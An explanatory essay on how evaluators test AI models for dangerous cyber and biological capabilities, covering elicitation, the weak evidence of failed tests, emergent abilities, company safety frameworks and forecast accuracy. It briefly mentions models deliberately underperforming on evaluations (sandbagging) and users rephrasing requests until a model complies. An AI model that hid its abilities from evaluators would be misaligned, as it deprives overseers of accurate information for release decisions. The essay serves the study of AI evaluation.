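# Anticipating dangerous AI capabilities without anchoring on assumed behaviour

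## What can a test for dangerous capabilities show?

Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests that AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run on an AI model to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm or cause such harm on its own. The most common subjects are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Many of these tests take place before a model is released, and companies base their release decisions partly on the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

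Evaluators can't test a model for everything, so they first have to form a view of what it might be able to do, who would misuse it and how. That view determines which tests they run, how hard they try, and what they conclude if they find nothing. Evaluators who stay too close to their first guess, which psychologists call anchoring, can miss an ability that lies outside it. How much harm a wrong guess does depends on how strong the test result is as evidence.

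### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what the model tends to do when nobody steers it. A model that turns down 99 in 100 requests for help with an attack has a low propensity to help, but the refusals don't show how good its help would be. Similarly, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic argue that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real use. A user can rephrase a request several times, or gradually change the context, until the model complies.

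Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. Under-elicitation occurs when testers get worse performance from a model than a determined user could.

Whether a capability is dangerous depends on who has it and what else they have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The primer compares that path to a ladder. A state or a criminal group already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and the model may add others. The same model can therefore matter much more to a well-equipped organisation than to a novice without a laboratory. A threat model describes such a path by stating who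 or what could cause harm with the model, and by which steps.

A cyber threat model, for example, might describe criminals who have already broken into one computer in a company and want to spread through the rest of the network. Evaluators cannot test a model on a real company, so they build an imitation network and ask the model to move through that. This is a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. Evaluators also need a threshold, the level of performance at which the capability counts as dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests that the threshold in this case could be writing malicious code and moving through the network with a high probability that standard security products will not notice. The same paper says evaluators must agree on the threshold when they design the test. If they wait until they have the scores, they can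 change the threshold to suit them.

In biology the proxy is harder to choose. The threat model might describe an untrained person who tries to make a pathogen. Evaluators could test whether such a person, with the model's help, can write a workable laboratory plan or carry out harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. The result can depend on which test they choose. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. Both studies measured uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to a model, but the first measured it in written planning and the second in laboratory work.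 An evaluator who had seen only one of them would have judged the risk quite differently from one who had seen only the other.

Red-teaming relies less on a fixed list of tasks. A red team is a group of people, or an automated system, that acts as an adversary, looks for weaknesses the planners missed and can change its approach as the model responds. Its results are less consistent, however. Bengio and colleagues note that they can vary considerably with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

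### Success and failure are unequal evidence

If a model completes a task, it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure shows only that the model did not complete the task with these prompts, these tools and this number of attempts, and another attempt might succeed.

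A model's score can change greatly with the set-up of the test. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. On one class of flaw, the buffer overflow, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so the original 5% reflected the set-up rather than a fixed property of the model.

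This was an extreme case of a common pattern. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that on certain agentic tasks, better elicitation changed performance far more than moving from one model version to another. On such tasks, a careless test of a new model could reveal less capability than a careful test of its predecessor.

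Ordinary benchmarks measure average performance, but a test for dangerous capabilities needs to measure the best performance a model can achieve, because an attacker whose agent gets stuck can restart it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that agents often stop for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a refusal, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots) or a server fault. If a person steps in to clear the obstacle, the result is closer to the model's upper limit than the results of many unattended runs that all stop at the same CAPTCHA.

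A success also needs some caution, because it proves that the model can do the proxy task, and the real task may be harder. Bengio and colleagues describe multiple-choice tests that models can pass by using shortcuts, and data contamination, where the test questions were already in the training data. In both cases the score overstates what the model can do, so evaluators may report a dangerous capability that the model lacks.

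### What remains after a failed test

How reassuring is a test that finds nothing? Let *p* be the prior probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects the capability if the model has it. Assume for now that the test gives no false positives.

A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the model has the capability and the test misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or the model lacks it and there is nothing to find, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that the capability is present after all is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

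P(present | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

If 300 of 1,000 models have some dangerous ability, *p* is 0.30. A test with a sensitivity of 0.90 detects the ability in 270 of them and misses 30. The 700 models without the ability also pass, so 30 of the 730 clean results, or about 4%, are wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.40, the test misses 180 models, and about 20% of the 880 clean results are wrong.

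Suppose the correct values are *p* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.40, but the evaluator thinks the ability is unlikely and the test is excellent, and so uses *p* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.90. The evaluator will report a remaining probability of about 0.5%, when the correct answer is about 20%.

| Prior *p* | Sensitivity *s* | Probability that the capability is present after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 20.5% |
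| 0.30 | 0.90 | 4.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5% |

Expectations affect this calculation twice, through the prior and through the belief that the test would have caught the ability. The errors compound because the odds after a clean result equal the odds before it multiplied by the miss rate, (1 − *s*). In the example, the prior odds are about eight times too low and the assumed miss rate is six times too low, so the final odds are nearly fifty times too low. Correcting only one error still leaves the evaluator's estimate at 3% or 4%. The two errors may well occur together in practice, since someone who finds an ability implausible has little reason to work hard at eliciting it.

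The test result supplies neither number, but evaluators can at least try to measure sensitivity. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security company, Kaur (2026) recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model that certainly has the ability and counting how often it succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Even a published rate would be an imperfect guide to the target model, which may respond differently to the same procedure, especially if it underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

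Repeating a test helps if the repeats are independent. With a prior of 0.30 and a sensitivity of 0.40, one clean result lowers the probability that the model has the capability to about 20%, and five independent clean results lower it to about 3%. But Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each shaped by the last reply, as a single trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. If five teams all leave out the same necessary tool, they will all fail to find the capability, and the fifth failure will add almost no evidence to the first.

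A clean result can still be strong evidence against common failures. If a model produces harmful output in 1% of responses to a certain kind of prompt, the chance of seeing none in 520 independent prompts is only 0.5%, so a clean result nearly rules out a rate that high. That chance rises to 59% if the true rate is 0.1%, and to 95% if it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of the usual size can certify models against common failures but are far too small to do so for rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation also assumes independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many variants of one template. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation between them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

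These figures measure how often a model misbehaves under a given set of prompts, which is closer to propensity than to capability. Kaur accepts that a clean result, even on a large benchmark, is little evidence of whether any elicitation could make the model produce the output.

### The cost of a false alarm

In the calculation so far, the test had no false positives. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 models have the ability, and that the test flags 90% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. It then flags 45 models that have the ability and 95 that don't, so about two in three positive results are false. A positive result from an error-prone test of a rare ability needs checking before anyone acts on it.

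False alarms also make clean results less informative. In Kaur's more general formula, a clean result multiplies the odds by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀), where *q*₁ is the rate at which the procedure raises an alarm on dangerous models and *q*₀ is the rate on acceptable ones. With no false alarms, this reduces to (1 − *s*). If both rates are 90%, the multiplier is 1 and a clean result provides no information. If a red team reports that it breaks nine models in ten, readers therefore also need its false-alarm rate to judge what its failure to break a model shows.

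A company that acts on a false alarm may hold back a useful system, or spend weeks of expert time looking for an ability the system doesn't have. In cybersecurity, defenders may be the ones who lose access. CSIS warns against restricting cyber-capable models too tightly. It gives the example of Hugging Face, an AI company that used AI after an intrusion in July 2026 to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work that would otherwise have taken days. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma for governments: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

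Kaur turns the trade-off into a rule. If releasing a dangerous model would do *L* times as much harm as a needless delay, release is justified only when the odds of danger are at or below 1 to *L*. With *L* at 100, an evaluator who accepts the 0.5% figure releases the model, while one who accepts 4% or 20% waits. With *L* at 10, the rule allows release at 4% but not at 20%, and with *L* at 3 it allows release at both. The choice of *L* is a value judgement that no test can settle, but evaluators can state it openly, which shows how much a decision depends on the assumed prior and sensitivity.

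### How far can a test bound the worst case?

In a recent review, Bengio and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, and that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. They give three reasons why test results differ from real-world behaviour: many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and no set of tests made in advance can cover every way a general-purpose system might fail.

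Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that evaluations based on observed behaviour cannot set any upper bound on capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance. In terms of the formula, evaluators do not know *s* for the model they are testing. This is a weaker claim than saying that a failed test is worthless. A well-measured positive control gives some grounds for estimating *s*, and a high value gives a clean result considerable weight. But if evaluators can only guess at *s*, the bound is also a guess.

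They allow one partial exception, for misuse. There the evaluator only needs to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. An evaluation team can have advantages over an attacker, including versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further on the dangerous task. If the team still fails, a less well-equipped attacker probably will too. This argument no longer holds once attackers obtain the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because they can then modify it in the same ways. It is also much weaker against a state with its own experts. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the evaluations of the time did not meet the standard even for misuse.

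The comparison with an outside attacker does not apply to a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out. It might also have abilities that nobody considered. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might notice biological threats that people overlook. For an ability that no one thinks to test, *s* is zero, and a clean record on every other test barely changes the probability that the model has it.

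## Where do evaluators get their expectations of a model?

By the time evaluators receive a new model, they can usually draw on a threat model, the scores of earlier models in the same family, benchmark trends, results from smaller training runs, the views of specialists, and the developer's account of how it built the model.

Evaluators start with a threat model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets five conditions that an ability must meet before OpenAI commits to measuring it at each major deployment. The ability must open a plausible path to harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), it must be something people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: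 biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Others, such as sandbagging and autonomous replication, are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without the same commitment to test. The measurement condition is reasonable, but it can put a dangerous ability in the second group just because the tests for it are immature.

Evaluators use earlier models as a baseline. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that stayed below its thresholds, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the next full version can be very different. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber its highest cyber rating, one level above that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

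Benchmark trends cover more models but are less directly related to any particular danger. Perplexity, one of the most general measures, shows how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed using it, together with other evaluations, as a basis for industry-wide capability limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) also describes an experiment in which two models with the same perplexity performed very differently on practical tasks when the data differed from their training data.

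A developer can forecast a large model's performance at lower cost by training several small models, plotting how performance rises with size, and extending the curve to the size of the model it plans to build. This often works well for overall prediction error but is much less certain for particular abilities.

When evaluators have no trend to extrapolate, they rely on specialists. Domain experts wrote OpenAI's biological tests, which cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. But experts know best how people do these things. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that an AI system acting on its own might take a route no human would, and so might not need the skills the experts chose to test.

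Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them about its data, training methods and computing power. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be feasible to track these inputs if developers have to report them honestly, but at present outsiders often can't check them. For example, OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and InfoCom notes that third parties cannot verify them. The developer may not know what to expect either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game".

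### From a threat to a stop rule

These expectations eventually have to lead to a decision. Barnett and Thiergart find that company safety plans for models that do not exist yet appear to follow a chain of five steps, each of which needs its own assumption. The chain relies on precursor abilities, which evaluators expect a model to gain before the dangerous one.

| Step | What has to be true | Can evaluators justify it? (Barnett and Thiergart's view) |
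|---|---|---|
| 1. List the ways future models could cause harm | The list covers every relevant threat | Perhaps in time for misuse; not for autonomous systems |
| 2. Choose precursor abilities | A model can't gain the dangerous ability without gaining these first | Not rigorously at present |
| 3. Design proxy tasks for the precursors | A model that fails the proxy task lacks the precursor | Perhaps for misuse, with enough expertise; unclear for autonomous systems |
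| 4. Try to get the model to do the tasks | The testers draw out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have better access than attackers; unclear for autonomous systems |
| 5. Stop development or deployment if a precursor appears, until precautions are in place | The precursor appears early enough for a test to catch it | No, because nobody can predict the size of the gap |

The second and fifth assumptions matter most. Some orderings are fairly safe to assume. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. But researchers have no general method for showing that one ability must come before another, and if a model can gain the dangerous ability without first gaining the expected one, evaluators will get no warning.

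Even a true precursor is useful only if evaluators have time to notice it before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose a company tests its models each time training compute grows fourfold, and the dangerous ability appears at twice the compute the precursor required. A model could then have neither ability at one test and both at the next. Barnett and Thiergart add that both abilities might depend on a third factor and appear together, in which case testing more often would not help.

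Every step in the chain also assumes that evaluators track everything that makes the next model more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as compute, and that they can turn those inputs into accurate forecasts. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no track record of such forecasts.

They propose requiring developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and halting development if the justification is inadequate. They think several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a strict version of the rule would stop all high-risk development now, regardless of test results. The publication requirement is easier to accept on its own, because it would at least let outsiders see which assumptions a safety claim depends on.

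### Do new abilities arrive without warning?

Whether there is a usable gap depends on how abilities develop as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a well-known case from the same year, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

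Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The usual score gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a model must get ten independent steps right to complete a task. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step it completes 3% of tasks, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic, the curves became much smoother. Larger test sets also revealed small gains that had looked like zero.

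Berti and colleagues are not convinced that this settles the question. Partial credit counts matching symbols, so a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 loses credit for only one symbol, although its answer is off by 7,000. Wei's group had also already found that some abrupt improvements remained under partial credit, in modular arithmetic, French-to-English translation and two other tasks.

Newer experiments support the view that some jumps are real. In 2025 Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. When the biographies' share of the mixture was below a critical level, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but they learned quickly once the share was above that level. The transition was visible in the prediction error, which is a continuous measure.

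Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits parts of both positions. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only the random starting point. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The proportion that had learned it rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on luck. The two groups remained visible under a continuous score.

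Data pooled across many models look even smoother. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This doesn't rule out sudden jumps in individual models, because a curve fitted to thousands of models can be smooth even if many of them jump.

The precautions evaluators need when extrapolating from small models depend on what causes a jump. If the scoring causes it, they can record partial progress and anticipate the ability. They still have to work out when partial progress becomes success, because an attacker has to complete the whole task. If chance in training causes the jump, a single small run is weak evidence. When 30% of runs at some size acquire an ability, one run will miss it 70% of the time, and five independent runs will all miss it about 17% of the time. The large model also comes from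 a single run, so even a good extrapolation gives only a probability that it will have the ability.

### Forecasting emergence from inside the model

More recently, researchers have looked for warning signs in the network's internal workings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Induction has a known precursor, a component that looks back at the preceding token (a word or part of a word). Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in random seed. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of training. The overall training error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

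Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new runs. The ability arrived within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. But the rule assumed a fixed gap between the precursor and the ability, and halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, more than doubled that gap. A proportional rule, which put the ability's arrival at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor had formed, worked better and passed a further test on five new runs.

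The same experiments show how a precursor can raise a false alarm. Howe built ten models that could not learn induction and trained them on a language in which looking at the preceding token was useful for other reasons. All ten developed the precursor, so an alarm based on it alone was wrong every time. When the alarm also required an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour, there were no false alarms.

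This is encouraging for the second and fifth assumptions in the chain, but the evidence covers only one ability in two-layer models. The precursor also appeared before the ability in public models of up to about 1 billion parameters, but there were too few comparable runs to test the forecasts. Howe does not claim that the method works on frontier models. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor circuit, and a company that trains a frontier model only once has no matching models that lack the ability, so it cannot measure false alarms.

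### How companies turn expectations into thresholds

Companies have to set thresholds without such forecasts. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its policy covers and sets a cutoff score for each test in advance. If the model scores below the cutoffs, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for slower, more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

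OpenAI's testers aim to match what the attacker in the threat model could get out of the system, so they use its strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they may also fine-tune it. OpenAI still treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolding and elicitation techniques keep improving. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that these tests are meant to establish an upper bound. OpenAI says it allows for the uncertainty and reassesses its tests as needed, but its account of the method gives no numerical safety margin.

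Suspecting that a model has a dangerous capability can also lead evaluators to test it more. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model, based on test results and expert assessments. It then ran more evaluations and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. The framework behind these decisions dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way, and OpenAI was still using the Critical rating in November.

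Google DeepMind relies more openly on advance notice. When it introduced its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to show that a model was approaching a dangerous level before it got there. This plan depends on the fifth assumption. Version 3.1, of April 2026, adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level. The earlier trigger gives Google DeepMind more time to respond only if models pass through the lower level first.

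Anthropic has moved away from a fixed set of capability levels. Its first policy, in 2023, defined these levels and the safeguards each would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for external review. More of the company's expectations should therefore appear as written arguments that a reviewer can challenge, though how much this helps depends on what the reports contain.

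Most of these policies start from harms that somebody has already named. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its policy promises. They also predate the 2026 versions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies.

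### Why evaluators can't do without expectations

Evaluators cannot test a model on every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word prompts, and tools, files and further messages add more possibilities. Nearly all of these prompts are nonsense, but deciding which ones to skip requires an expectation about what could matter.

Even if evaluators test only sensible tasks, there are too many to cover. With 1,000 tasks, ten yes-or-no choices about the set-up and ten attempts at each combination, an evaluator would need more than 10 million runs. Some of those runs would take hours of an expert's time or weeks in a laboratory. Somebody would also have chosen the 1,000 tasks based on their idea of what the model might do.

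## How accurate have expectations of AI capabilities been?

Most expectations of AI models are too vague to score because they lack a number or a date. In a few cases, researchers asked for specific forecasts before the results came in. Forecasters in two surveys about biology made large errors in opposite directions. Models passed a virology test years earlier than most forecasters expected, but they helped novices in a laboratory much less than expected.

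### A virology milestone arrived years early

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures risky knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, in a comparison the Institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

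The participants may have misjudged the virologists as well as the models. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the human teams were measured only after the survey, so participants had to guess how well a top team would do. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored about 44% on the test. Someone who imagined a top team scoring 80% would have put the date when AI would match that team much too late, even if they had judged the models accurately.

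Any early tally of long-range forecasts will also contain too many underestimates of AI progress, because a result in 2025 can refute a forecast of "after 2030" but nothing can confirm it until 2031. The Institute asked about thirteen possible abilities. By spring 2025 it considered one milestone met and another, strong answers to long questions about biological threats, likely met. Forecasts about the others may still prove accurate.

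### Novices got less help than forecasters expected

The trial with 153 novices that CSIS cites tested practical laboratory work rather than answers to written questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

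The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Nobody gave them protocols, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

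Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core wet lab tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 forecasters predicted in the second half of 2025, before they knew these results. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

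| Source of the estimate | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a success rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, so that forecast was clearly too high. The forecast for the other group was less obviously wrong, because if the true rate was 12%, five or fewer people in a group of 76 would succeed about 9% of the time.

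The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but these are small groups. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although the same ranking appeared in more than 75% of their resampled data. The ranking also depends on which quantity is scored. Hong and colleagues pooled data from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for the core sequence by 1.3, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.35. The virologists' medians imply the same multiplier of 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, which is within that range. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but the virologists seem to have misjudged mainly the novices rather than AI.

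The trial leaves the size of AI's effect fairly uncertain. Counting only complete successes, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be to AI raising it 2.6 times. The forecasters' overall medians, 27% with AI and 12% without, imply a ratio of 2.25, which is within that range. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

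Results on smaller steps were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish, and probably how much AI would help, but the trial does not show that AI gave no help.

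Learning the result changed the forecasters' view of the danger only slightly. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a success rate of 7% with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone did so in 2030.

The virology result seems to have had little effect on perceived risk either. In the Institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI had matched that team by the time of the laboratory forecasts, yet the new group's initial median was again 0.3%. The groups differed, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Still, an evaluator who relied on the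 earlier experts' conditional forecast would have expected a fivefold increase.

### Extending the trend in benchmark scores

Forecasters can also extrapolate from past scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in two steps. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The ratings use the Elo system, familiar from chess, and have no upper limit. Pimpale and colleagues drew a straight line through the ratings of the best models over time, then fitted a curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

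rating = *c* × release date + *d*

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × rating + *b*))

The letters *a* to *d* are constants estimated from existing models. The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. A straight line through the scores themselves would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible.

The method was tested on 38 models, divided into four groups by release date. The equations were fitted to the oldest group and used to predict the scores of the next, and this was repeated with more of the data. For the best models, the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when scores were predicted directly from the release date. Replacing the Arena rating with a summary of other benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but many public frontier models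 lacked the necessary benchmark scores, while almost all had an Arena rating. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the test is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

The forecasts covered three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises; and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best public set-ups | Date for a high score (95% range) |
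|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1, the expert baseline, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The SWE-Bench forecast is the easiest to check. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% when it announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is six points below the forecast for the best set-ups, a gap smaller than the method's typical error on past data. It is also far above the 54% forecast for a simple set-up, but testing that forecast fairly would require the same scaffold.

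The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The audit also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which raises scores. A forecast can therefore be closer to the reported score than to the models' real skill.

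Scoring the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts requires the same attention to scaffolds and numbers of attempts. The RE-Bench forecast is also very weak, because its date range covers nearly eight years and few outcomes could contradict it.

These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed level of elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench problems with the paper's simple scaffold, but 62% with the best public scaffold. Assuming the simple set-up moves the forecast date for a 90% score from March 2026 to January 2028. An evaluator who wants to predict when a model will become dangerous therefore has to decide which set-up an attacker would use, which can't be inferred from the trend.

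### The 2026 panel and METR's time horizons

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no fixed maximum. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

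On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Modest further progress would make all three medians too low.

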